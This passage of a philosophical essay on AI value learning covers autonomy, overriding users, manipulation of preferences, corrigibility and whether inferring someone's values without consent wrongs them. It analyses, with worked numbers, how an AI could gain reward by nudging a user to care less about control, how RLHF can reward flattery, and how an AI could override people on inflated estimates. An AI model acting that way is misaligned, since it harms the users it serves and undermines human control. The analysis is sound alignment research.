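Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, later studied why people value control. They used experiments in France and Japan to measure how much of that value came from a desire for independence from other people, a desire for power, and a desire for self-reliance. Participants in both countries placed a significant intrinsic value on holding control. Self-reliance was the only significant motive in either country, which surprised the researchers.

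This affects what a learner should look for. If self-reliance means wanting one's results to depend on one's own efforts, Ann might be as unhappy to have a coin decide for her as to have an adviser do it. Someone who cared about sovereignty in Feinberg's sense would object specifically to another person taking over. The experiments provide little evidence that people have this objection, at least for the kinds of decision they used, but they don't show that people would be equally relaxed if someone else decided whom they married.

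How much people value control also seems to depend on how smoothly they reach decisions. In a 2020 experiment, teams that decided smoothly placed a much lower intrinsic value on decision rights than individuals did, often one the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Teams that had conflicts while deciding placed a very high value on those rights. A learner that measured this value in one setting could therefore badly misjudge it in another.

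A group average doesn't reveal what Ann wants either. The experiments give a learner good reason to take seriously that she may value deciding for its own sake, instead of treating every costly rejection as a mistake. They could also supply a starting estimate of how much she values it. But a learner that relied on the average would give too much control to people who find choosing a burden, like the adviser's client, and too little to people who care about it more than most.

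### What people approve of when they defer to an AI

Ann's rejections meant giving something up, whereas many people who use AI systems hand over decisions they could make themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and the AI assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked.

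Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, and for conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions and actions. They call this disempowerment potential. Some users, for example, repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the answers word for word. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person valued or did next. AI models classified the conversations, and in a validation test over 95% of their ratings were within one severity level of human ratings.

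Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs up than the average interaction. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subjects.

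The ratings were different when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below average where users had acted on judgements or messages that were not really their own. It was still above average where they had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false. The low ratings are less informative than they seem, because the researchers often identified those cases by users' expressions of regret.

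A learner that relied on the thumbs up might infer that people place little value on deciding for themselves. Sharma and colleagues suggest two explanations for the high ratings. People may like these exchanges at the time although the exchanges do not serve their long-term interests, or there may be "a robust human desire to defer". They do not regard deference as a problem in itself, and note that adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority. The adviser's client, who has thought about it for years, would sincerely give a thumbs up, but so would someone who trusted the AI too much or someone who was tired that evening but would hate to live this way.

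The ratings cannot distinguish between these people, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that returned the decision to her. Users also choose whether to leave a rating, so those who do may differ from those who don't.

People's willingness to follow advice does not show that they benefit from it. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. If that result holds more widely, good outcomes alone cannot explain why people defer. They may overestimate how good the advice is, or be glad not to have to decide.

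Developers use judgements like these to train AI systems. A preference model learns to predict which of several replies people would prefer, and its predictions serve as a reward in training. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would encourage disempowering replies. They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers selected the best from increasingly large samples of these replies.

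The proportion of disempowering replies stayed about the same as the preference model had more replies to choose from. The model did not favour deference as strongly as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did little to protect people from it. The conversations were artificial, and the AI that graded the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one reply added that the user knew best, although adding this does not give the user more control over the decision.

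Sharma and colleagues suggest researching training methods that use users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction. Such methods would give a learner different evidence but leave open which of a person's judgements it should trust. Suppose a man asks an AI to write to his former partner, is delighted with the message, and the next morning regrets sending it. His regret may mean that he wanted to speak for himself. But in the cases Sharma and colleagues describe, such messages often led to conflict or rejection, so he may regret only that this one failed. Better evidence would come from people whose messages succeeded but who still wished they had written their own.

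## Whether maximising a value for autonomy respects it

Suppose a learner gets past these difficulties and finds out exactly how much Ann values deciding for herself. An AI that maximises her utility function will give her control its correct weight, alongside her income, her health and everything else she cares about. The critic in the 2019 exchange thought this would amount to respecting her autonomy. But the AI can still go wrong if it misjudges the things it weighs against her control, and some philosophers deny that respecting a person is a matter of weighing at all.

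### A correct weight and a mistaken estimate

Suppose choosing her own home is worth 5 units of utility to Ann, and the AI knows this. Apart from that, the home the AI would choose is better for her by 2 units. Overriding her would therefore change her utility by 2 − 5 = −3, so the AI should let her choose.

However, the AI has to estimate the figure of 2. Its estimate is equally likely to be 5 too low or 5 too high, so it gets either −3 or 7. If it trusts its estimate, it leaves Ann alone when it gets −3 and overrides her when it gets 7, because 7 is more than her 5. Overriding her leaves her 3 worse off. Over 100 such decisions, it can expect to override her 50 times, leaving her 150 worse off in total while recording a gain of 100.

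The AI's errors average zero, but their effects on Ann do not cancel out. An underestimate changes nothing, because the AI should have left her alone anyway, while an overestimate makes it act. The more ways to improve Ann's life the AI considers, the more likely it is to find a false reason to take over. If it considers ten homes, each really better by 2 and each with an independent error, the probability that at least one looks better by 7 is over 0.999.

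One could reply that a well-calibrated AI would discount such estimates. Suppose that overriding Ann brings a real gain of 2 in nine decisions out of ten and a real gain of 12 in the tenth. An estimate of 7 could then be an overestimate of 2, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or an underestimate of 12, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The average real gain behind an estimate of 7 is

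(0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 12) / 0.5 = 3

This is less than 5, so a calibrated AI leaves Ann alone. It overrides her only when its estimate is 17. That estimate must come from a real gain of 12, so overriding her makes her 7 better off.

| How the AI decides | Estimates at which it overrides Ann | Average effect on her per decision |
|---|---|---|
| It trusts its estimate | 7 and 17 | −0.65 |
| It discounts correctly | 17 | +0.35 |
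| It never overrides her | None | 0 |

The reply is right about such an AI, but the AI has to know how often overriding people really brings a large gain. If it wrongly believed that this happened in half of all decisions, it would treat an estimate of 7 as a real gain of 7 and override Ann just as the trusting AI does. To learn the true frequency, it would need a record of how past overrides turned out. A record of small decisions may be a poor guide to large ones, such as whom to marry. The AI would also have to score the recorded outcomes with its learned utility function, so a mistake in that function could distort both its estimates and the evidence it used to check them.

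### Authority and degrees of caring

Even the calibrated AI overrides Ann when its estimate is 17. The AI is right about the gain, and she is better off by her own standards. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, gives a reason to think overriding her could still be disrespectful.

Darwall compares parents feeding a small child with the same parents when their middle-aged daughter comes to visit. They may decide what the child eats by considering only her welfare, including how unpleasant she finds the food. But they should not press the adult daughter to eat her broccoli after she has refused. Suppose they give full weight to autonomy's part in her well-being and still conclude that she would be better off eating it. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken. Even if they were right, he thinks their reasoning would contain "one or two thoughts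 too many", because they would be treating what she eats as a question about her welfare when she has the authority to demand that they leave the choice to her.

He therefore distinguishes autonomy as a benefit from autonomy as a demand. The daughter could argue that making her own choices is good for her, which would give anyone who could help a reason to let her make them. Or she could tell her parents to back off. Her demand gives them a reason to do so that exists only because she has the standing to make it. It also makes them answerable to her, so they owe her an apology if they ignore it.

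Ann's 5 measures how much she cares about choosing, or how much she benefits from it. Darwall holds that her authority does not depend on that number, so a woman who cared half as much would have the same right to be left alone. He also suspects that this authority explains much of the appeal of moral theories based on preferences. He conjectures that economists and philosophers moved from pleasure to preferences during the last century partly because they felt that people should have a kind of vote on matters that concern them. Ambitious value learning may seem respectful for the same reason, but an AI that has learned what Ann would choose can still overrule her.

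The two kinds of autonomy also have different implications when one interference would prevent another. Suppose Ben plans to interfere with Carla, but would be shocked into giving up his plan if an AI interfered with Ann in exactly the same way. There will be one interference whatever the AI does. If autonomy matters only as something good for the world to contain, the AI has no reason to prefer either outcome. If Ann can demand that others leave her alone, the AI has a reason not to interfere with her itself.

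Consequentialists can answer that valuing autonomy does not commit anyone to this last claim. They can put a person's own priorities above any theory of what is good for her, let her make imprudent choices, ignore what other people want her life to be like, and then try to bring about as much autonomy as possible. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Many people say that respect for his autonomy forbids this, because he should decide what happens to his body. But the five also have wishes about what happens to their bodies, and pushing him would give five people the future they want instead of one. So anyone who forbids the push must rely on a difference between harming people and allowing them to be harmed. That difference needs its own defence, and the best one may be that people's lives go better when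 others have no right to use their bodies without permission.

This answer shows that one can value autonomy and reject Darwall's constraint, but it does not refute the constraint, which Darwall bases on the authority to make demands. Ann's demand applies to the AI that would interfere with her, while Carla's applies to Ben. The disagreement matters in practice if an AI serves millions of people, because such an AI may often be able to prevent two interferences by committing one.

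Designers could make a utility function follow Darwall's constraint by penalising the AI's own overrides so heavily that no gain could outweigh the penalty. However, they could not learn the size of the penalty from Ann's preferences, because the constraint does not depend on how much she cares. They would have to write that part of the function by hand, which ambitious value learning was meant to make unnecessary.

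### When predicted agreement can replace asking

An AI that knows Ann's utility function can often predict that she would agree to something, and might act on that prediction without asking her. Enoch considers two objections to relying on such hypothetical consent. One is that it isn't consent, just as water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't help someone who is thirsty now. The other is that it adds nothing to the person's reasons for agreeing. If an unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live already seems reason enough to give it.

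Enoch uses the case of an unconscious Christian Scientist, who would refuse a transfusion because of her faith, to answer the objection that hypothetical consent adds nothing. A doctor who thinks her religion is mistaken still has a reason to respect that refusal, and would have the same reason if the patient belonged to another religion that forbade transfusions. The commitment matters because it is deeply hers, whether or not it is correct. A good value learner would pick up facts of this kind, so it could do much for nonalienation, meaning a life that fits the person's own values.

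It does much less for sovereignty. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but once he insists, the decision is his, whatever he would have decided under other conditions. Enoch also mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend a book to anyone who asked but would resent someone who took it without asking. An AI could correctly predict that she would say yes and still wrong her by taking the book.

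Whether a prediction is enough therefore depends partly on whether the person can answer. Suppose a patient would refuse a transfusion only out of an anxiety that she does not identify with. Giving her the transfusion violates her sovereignty if she is awake and refuses, but Enoch sees no serious problem if she is unconscious, because sovereignty then no longer seems relevant in the same way. He thinks having the final say about sex is so important that hypothetical consent cannot substitute for actual consent.

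An AI assistant can usually ask Ann a question in a few seconds, so it rarely has the doctor's excuse. Asking about every trivial decision would burden her, but she can give it general permission to handle some of them, which is actual consent.

A person's deep values sometimes also conflict with her predicted answer. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is as committed as the first but, if awake, would have given in to fear and accepted the transfusion. He is not sure what the doctor should do. An AI would have to decide whether her acceptance would have reflected her values or been a mistake, so its model of her mistakes could determine whether she received the blood.

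### Private choices and other people's preferences

An AI that serves several people must also combine their preferences. In 1970 Sen proved that this can conflict with letting each person decide private matters. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sexual content, and two people who might read it. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose a lewd man to it. The lewd man would enjoy the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of the prude having to read it. Their preferences could have these numbers:

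| | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the prude | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Utility for the lewd man | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | 10 |

If what each man reads is his own business, the prude should settle whether he reads the book or nobody does. He prefers that nobody does, so nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. The lewd man should settle whether he reads it or nobody does, and he prefers to read it, so his reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it. Together, these rankings form a circle, in which every outcome ranks below another. Sen proved that no rule can avoid such circles for every possible set of preferences if it always follows unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one private choice each.

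An AI that maximised the total would give the book to the prude. Each man would then do the opposite of what he would have chosen for himself, although both prefer this to the lewd man reading it. They could reach the same result by agreement, with the prude promising to read the book if the lewd man doesn't, and they would then be using their authority over their own reading. An AI that imposed the result because it predicted this agreement would bypass that authority.

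One solution is to ignore what each man wants the other to read. The lewd man then gets the book. This protects their private choices, but both men prefer another available result. It also requires the AI to separate preferences about one's own life from preferences about other people's lives. If everyone in a religious community wants a young man not to leave, an AI could ignore their wishes. But if his leaving would put them in danger, their wishes would also be about their own lives.

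Sobel (1998), by contrast, objects in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* to moral theories that take people into account only by promoting their well-being, because people care about much else. Someone might prefer saving 10,000 acres of rain forest to a boost to her career, without thinking that this would make her own life go better. Sobel's "autonomy principle" would let each informed person decide where to put the weight that morality gives her. The prude could put his weight on keeping the book from the lewd man. People would control what they contribute to a collective decision but have no final say over any part of it, so someone could put all her weight on her own privacy and still lose that privacy.

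People can also lose control when nobody has preferences about how anyone else lives. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated AI assistants that helped one user in a simple grid world while a bystander was present. An assistant that increased the user's influence over what happened next could reduce the bystander's. This happened in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. The bystander could lose influence merely because the assistant's objective left him out, though a grid world is much simpler than a home or an office.

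### Making people care less

All these examples keep Ann's values fixed. An AI that talks to her every day might change them, and could then get a higher score by weakening her concern for autonomy than by respecting her autonomy.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning to cover this possibility. Their model includes a person's cognitive state, θ, meaning everything that affects how she evaluates what happens. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move her from one state to another. The designer must then decide whose evaluation counts. A natural choice is to score each step by what the person wants at that step, which they call real-time reward:

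U = Σ R(s, a, s′; θ at that step)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action and s′ is the next state.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who does not want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. If the system plans three or more steps ahead, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

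Ann's autonomy could be at risk in the same way. Suppose a decision is worth 7 to her if she makes it. If the AI makes it, the result is worth 10, but she dislikes losing control, which subtracts 5 and leaves only 5. The AI should therefore leave the decision to her. Alternatively, it could spend weeks nudging her until she no longer minds. The nudging would irritate her, which subtracts 30 once, but each decision the AI made afterwards would be worth the full 10. Over 100 decisions, respecting her preference gives a total of 700, and changing it gives 1,000 − 30 = 970.

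Carroll and colleagues studied a simple setting with two reward functions and a change to the person that can't be undone. They proved that if the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy with a long enough horizon will change the person. For Ann, the averages are 10 after the change and 7 without it.

This calculation depends on where we set the zero of Ann's utility function, which is arbitrary and makes no difference while her values stay fixed. Instead of subtracting 5 when the AI decides, we could add 5 when Ann does. A decision would then be worth 12 if she made it and 10 if the AI did. The difference is still 2 in her favour, so she would behave the same way. But if she stopped caring about control, the score for each decision would now fall from 12 to 10. The AI would do better to make her care more, which would raise the score above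 12. We therefore cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether the AI would gain by weakening her attachment to autonomy or by strengthening it.

According to Carroll and colleagues, existing training methods resemble objectives with this problem. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time score each moment by what the user likes at that moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge an answer after reading it, so the method can reward whatever leads them to approve, including flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that some users told an AI assistant they could not think for themselves. Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Their data do not show that the assistant caused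 anyone's dependence.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives:

| Objective | How it would score what happens to Ann | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her values at each moment | Often rewards changing her values |
| Final reward | By the values she ends up with | Ignores any objection she had before the change |
| Initial reward | By the values she starts with | Can lock her into those values |
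| Natural shifts reward | By the values she would have had at each moment without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve on those values, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her values at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By her values at each moment, with the AI looking only one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward influence |
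| Privileged reward | By one set of values that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | By every set of values she could come to have, none of which may rank the result below doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Using Ann's initial values would remove the AI's reason to nudge her. By those values, a decision the AI makes is worth 5 however she feels about it later. But if she came to find choosing a burden after years of thought, as the adviser's client did, the AI would keep leaving decisions to her and might try to restore her old attitude. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns more generally that systems tied closely to people's past preferences will become increasingly misaligned as values change.

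Scoring outcomes by a person's initial values can also give an AI a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would come to hate the life. An AI that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though each step scores −10 by his new values.

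Two of the objectives offer stronger protection. Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence on how Ann's values develop. ParetoUD allows influence only if the overall result is good, or at least neutral, according to all her possible values. It would stop the AI from taking over her decisions, because by her present values that scores 5 and leaving them to her scores 7. But her present values would still count if she later came to hate choosing without any influence from the AI, so the AI could not take over then either. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if an AI cannot do anything unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. Both objectives also require defining what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, which may be hard for a system already part of someone's life.

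A less restrictive objective would allow good influences and forbid bad ones, but the same numbers could describe either an AI that manipulates Ann into giving up control or a therapist who helps a woman so anxious about control that she cannot let a friend choose a restaurant. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can reverse our judgement without changing the mathematics. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise argues that telling legitimate changes in preference from illegitimate ones requires understanding their causes. Checking whether Ann is satisfied afterwards does not help, since, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, satisfying expressed preferences does not distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. Ann might sincerely consent to the AI's control once it had changed her. Her consent would be extremely important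 but also suspicious, and Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, says consent is often suspicious despite its importance.

Ann may also have a higher-order preference against being changed. The model can represent such preferences only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes from one set of values to another, partly to capture autonomy better. Suppose her reward function assigns −200 to being made to care less. Nudging her then scores 970 − 200 = 770, which is still more than 700. The penalty would have to exceed 270 to protect her over 100 decisions, and 2,970 to protect her over 1,000. So even an explicit preference against manipulation can be outweighed if the AI expects to make enough decisions for her afterwards.

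### Why impose it on those who do not value it?

The critic in the 2019 exchange asked why anyone should impose autonomy on people who do not value it. The sketch's author replied that the same question applies to corrigibility, which is an AI's openness to correction, such as letting people shut it down or modify it. If people want a corrigible AI, a successful value learner should discover this and act accordingly. If they don't, why impose it on them? The author answered that corrigibility is useful when the learning has gone wrong, because an AI that is mistaken about people's values may also be mistaken about whether they want to correct it.

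The critic objected that the two cases differ because people want a corrigible AI only to help them get other things, whereas they probably want autonomy partly for its own sake. A successful value learner would therefore learn to value autonomy. It would not learn to be corrigible, because it would probably think it had a better way to give people what they ultimately wanted. On this view, designers have to build in corrigibility separately, but they don't have to do the same for a value for autonomy.

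The critic found a version of the argument that avoids the objection. Autonomy may be a final value, but designers can also build in respect for it as a means, in case the value learning is imperfect.

The choice of Ann's home shows when such a safeguard would be worthwhile. Suppose there is a probability p that the AI trusts its estimates, which costs her 0.65 per decision on average, and otherwise it discounts them correctly, which gains her 0.35. The average effect of letting it override her is

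p × (−0.65) + (1 − p) × 0.35 = 0.35 − p

A rule against overriding her is therefore better if p is above 0.35. If the AI is certain to be calibrated, the rule leaves her worse off by 0.35 per decision, which is the harm the sketch's author conceded. If mistakes do more harm than they do in this example, the rule is worth having at a lower p.

This also gives a reason not to lift the safeguard for everyone who seems indifferent to autonomy. The AI infers that indifference through the same learning process that may have failed. Someone may seem indifferent because she was tired when she pressed the thumbs-up button, or because an AI has spent weeks nudging her. If the safeguard were lifted whenever the AI inferred indifference, it would fail in some of the cases it was built for.

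People who are truly indifferent may lose little. The adviser's client could still hand all his decisions to the AI, provided he could dismiss it whenever he liked. He would lose more if he wanted to give up control permanently, which Feinberg thought people had a right to do. On Darwall's account, leaving him authority over his life imposes almost nothing on him, since he does not have to use it.

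The sketch's author also noted that people who keep their autonomy could later decide to run an AI that pursues their learned values without this restriction. They may not be able to reverse that decision, because an AI that was wrong about their values might not give control back. The safeguard is therefore most useful early, while nobody has a good estimate of p.

An AI that tries to respect Ann's autonomy still faces some of the problems of learning, because it must recognise when it is overriding or manipulating her. The sketch's author admitted that inferring what people understand and agree to raises much the same difficulties as inferring their values. If the AI relies on its own model of Ann to decide whether she has consented, an error in that model could both corrupt her utility function and disable the safeguard. A rule that the AI must stop when she says no depends on much less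 of the model, but it protects her only if she knows what the AI is doing.

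## Whether modelling someone's values without consent wrongs them

So far, Ann's complaints have been about what an AI does once it has learned her values. Suppose instead that it does nothing with them. Ann has told the company that runs her AI assistant that she doesn't want it to work out what she cares about. The assistant reads years of her public posts anyway and concludes, among other things, that she would rather be poor than have a manager. The company stores these conclusions but never looks at them. This has no effect on her life, and she never finds out about it.

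### Four acts

An AI that models Ann can do four things:

1. observe her, by reading her posts or recording her choices;
2. infer her values from what it has observed;
3. keep the resulting model;
4. act on the model, for instance by choosing which job adverts she sees.

Collecting information about someone, inferring her values from it, and using the result can each be wrong when the others are not. A burglar who photographs Ann's diary has done something wrong even if he can't read her handwriting. An old friend who learned her values over decades of frank conversation may wrong her only by describing them to her employer. *An Ethics For The New Surveillance* proposes judging surveillance by its means, the context and conditions of data collection, and its uses. Inference falls between collection and use, and ambitious value learning requires it. Even if a company observed Ann only where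 she had agreed to it, guarded its model of her, and acted only for her benefit, it would still have inferred her values.

### The argument from authority

The argument that inference by itself can wrong her has three premises:

1. People have authority over who knows certain things about them.
2. Their deepest values are among these things.
3. Anyone who infers those values after a person has refused overrides her authority.

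If the argument works, Ann has a complaint, though perhaps not a decisive one. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, distinguish infringing a right from violating it. A violation is wrong all things considered, while something more important can justify an infringement.

The fact that people keep secrets is not enough to support the first premise. In *Privacy, freedom, and respect for persons* (1971), the philosopher Stanley Benn distinguished two senses of "private". If a passer-by sees a couple in the bushes, what they did was not done in private. But a private room is still private when an intruder walks in, because calling it private means that others should not enter uninvited. Benn thought people's private affairs were like the room. If Ann's values are private in this sense, they remain private even after an AI discovers them.

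Benn's best-known argument was about secret watching. Someone who thinks she is alone decides what to do based on that belief, and a hidden watcher makes the belief false. He deceives her about her situation and frustrates her attempt to choose rationally, even if no harm follows. Benn concluded that the watcher fails to respect her as a chooser. The same could be true of secret modelling. Ann might ask her AI assistant for advice about a quarrel with her sister. She chooses her words to get that advice, while the assistant uses them to infer how much she would sacrifice for her family. The argument is weaker if the company has told her that the assistant does this, since she can then take it into account when deciding what to say.

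Menges (2024), in *The right to privacy and the deep self*, asks what sort of control this authority involves, and objects to the obvious answer, sovereignty, which means having the final say over whether others learn something. In Menges's counterexample, a housemate secretly scrambles a man's outgoing email, so the man cannot tell his friends abroad that he has fallen in love. The housemate has taken a decision away from him but has learned nothing about him, so this does not seem to violate his privacy.

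Menges therefore bases the right on nonalienation. Others should not acquire or pass on personal information about someone unless this flow of information expresses her "deep self" and does not conflict with it. Her deep self consists of her stable intrinsic desires, the things she wants for their own sake over a long period. So colleagues who listen at a keyhole while a man tells his partner about his hard childhood infringe his right even if none of his desires conflicts with their knowing. Ann can still give permission, even for something that conflicts with one of her deep desires. But an AI could not justify modelling her just by predicting that she had no objection. To be sure that it was allowed to model her, it would have to know her deep self, which is roughly what it is trying to learn.

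Rumbold and Wilson exclude judgements of character from the things a person has authority over. Other people decide whether someone is wise or modest, so it is not something she holds and can choose to reveal. Ann could not complain on grounds of privacy if her assistant judged her stubborn. Her willingness to take a pay cut to choose her own job looks more like a fact about her. A utility function consists largely of facts like this, so a person's values may be among the things she has authority over.

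Menges's account protects information when it is valuable to a person that she be the source of its flow. The value may be instrumental, as when a woman hides something that would expose her to discrimination. It may lie in what the telling means, as in Menges's example of Xenia, who wants to tell her parents herself that she is pregnant, but whose brother rings them first. Or it may be symbolic, as when a father discusses his twenty-year-old daughter's health with her doctor against her wishes. He treats her as less than a competent adult, even if the conversation does her good.

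The same fact can be protected in one place and not in another. Mentioning that a man has two hands requires no permission unless he lives somewhere that forces two-handed people to fight in an unjust war. By this test, Ann's liking for tea usually needs no protection, but the price at which she would give up her religion does, as does which of her friends she would miss least.

The right can also cover facts a person does not know about herself. Menges notes that people sometimes need years of psychotherapy to discover their intrinsic desires. A successful value learner could therefore identify some of Ann's values before she did. This could deprive Ann of the chance to find out first, much as Xenia's brother deprived Xenia of the chance to tell her parents.

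### A friend who guesses

The third premise seems to imply that much of what we do in ordinary life is wrong. Rumbold and Wilson mention a colleague whose new clothes and manner reveal a new relationship, and a sister whose remarks over dinner reveal that she has lost her job. They accept the awkward consequence that if we know someone is trying to keep a fact private, we infringe her right when we set out to deduce it, even from things she has said openly.

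They soften this in two ways. First, nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A guest who tastes a friend's coq au vin cannot help realising that the friend did not spend the summer training as a chef. Second, an infringement may be justified, for example if someone tells the family about his sister's job so that they can support her.

An AI company can rarely excuse modelling someone's values by saying it did so unintentionally. A language model may pick up something about a user's attitudes while answering her questions, without anyone intending it, but a company that builds, stores and updates an explicit utility function for her does so deliberately.

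### A stranger who reads public posts

In 2014 the Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched an app called Radar. People who signed up received an alert when someone they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress. The charity did not tell the people being monitored or ask for their consent. It said the app analysed only public posts, so "user privacy is not an issue". Critics started a petition within days, and the charity took Radar offline permanently nine days after the launch.

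The charity's defence follows a view that Rumbold and Wilson trace to the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She held that someone who leaves a picture where others can see it, even by accident, has waived her right that they not look at it. The same reasoning seems to cover anything they can infer from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident, just as a driver who forgets his keys in the car does not give the car away.

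Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress with a rare genetic disorder that she keeps secret. To promote research, she posts her DNA sequence online under her name, not realising that experts could diagnose her from it. Brian, a researcher, diagnoses her and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish the sequence but not the diagnosis, so Rumbold and Wilson think she kept her right over the diagnosis. They limit Brian's duty to what he had reason to think she wanted to keep private, so he may freely report the colour of her eyes.

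Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view. His Inference Principle is that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anybody's right to privacy. Suppose Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones wanted to keep his politics from Tim and didn't know that the truck could reveal them. But he told Tim about the truck freely, and Tim obtained the other data legitimately, so Mainz sees no step at which Tim wronged Jones.

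He also denies that accidental waiving is absurd, because if consent is a kind of communication, people can communicate more than they intend. He then challenges what Rumbold and Wilson's view would require of Tim. If Tim already knew about the correlation and knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, he would have some obligation to look away when Jones drove home, and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about the truck, even though Jones wanted him to listen.

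This is a strong objection to a duty that applies to human minds. It is much weaker against a duty that applies to a company, which can avoid modelling Ann's values by not running the program. But Mainz intends his principle to cover machines too, and his question about innocent steps still needs an answer.

One possible answer to Mainz is that an AI assistant often takes steps that are wrong even by his standard. He considers a doctor who asks a patient for facts, knowing that the patient does not realise what they imply and would not want the doctor to know it. Mainz allows that this may be deception, in which case his principle does not protect the doctor's inference. An assistant does much the same if it chats with Ann to collect evidence of her values while she thinks it is only helping her plan a holiday. The principle would still protect an assistant that inferred her values from posts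 she had published for everyone.

### A model that nobody uses

Ann's original complaint was about a model that sits in a file. Thomson held that a person can violate a man's right to privacy by looking at him or listening to him, but not just by knowing something about him. Some philosophers deny that there is a moral right to privacy at all. They argue that if there were, an omniscient God would violate everyone's, and few believers think God does. In their view, knowing something is a state that a person ends up in, so how she got there or what she does next can be wrong, but the knowledge itself cannot be.

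Even if this is right about knowledge, it settles little about AI. Unlike God as believers imagine him, a company has to act to find out what Ann values, by choosing to build and run a program.

Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder have argued that a belief can itself wrong someone. In one of their examples, a man who has struggled with alcohol comes home from a reception, eight months sober and proud of not having had a drink, but somebody has spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it and concludes that he has started drinking again. Although she says nothing, he can reasonably feel that she has wronged him by believing it. Basu and Schroeder think a belief requires more evidence when it could wrong someone. Their case is strongest when the belief is false or hasty. It applies less well to Ann if the learner models her values correctly and only on excellent evidence. One could also doubt that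 a file of numbers is a belief.

Menges's account raises a similar doubt. He discusses a neighbour who invents a device for seeing through walls but never turns it on. The neighbour infringes nobody's privacy, because he learns nothing. An AI that could model Ann but has not done so is like this device. The comparison is less clear once the AI has modelled her. For Menges, information flows when it moves from one party to another, so a secret in an unsent email does not flow until somebody reads it. If the AI is only a tool, its model of Ann is like that email until an employee opens the file. But if the AI is itself a party that can know things, the information flowed when it drew its conclusion. Ann's complaint is therefore stronger the more the AI resembles someone who knows her, even if no human ever learns what the AI has learned.

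*Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* describes a woman who discovers that a stranger in a remote country has seen nude photographs taken of her in secret, and that the photographs no longer exist. She has suffered no practical harm, but the discovery may distress her, and that distress is a harm even if it has no rational basis. Her distress explains the wrong only if she finds out. On Benn's argument, the photographer wronged her even if she never finds out, because he deceived her when he took the pictures.

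Keeping the model is a separate matter from making it. A thief could steal the file, or a new owner could buy the company and start using the model. Even if neither happens, the company has a power over Ann that it lacked before. She might object to that power, as the tenant objected to a landlord she fully trusted. The company could remove this objection by deleting the model, though it would still have inferred her values.

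### A person who has said no

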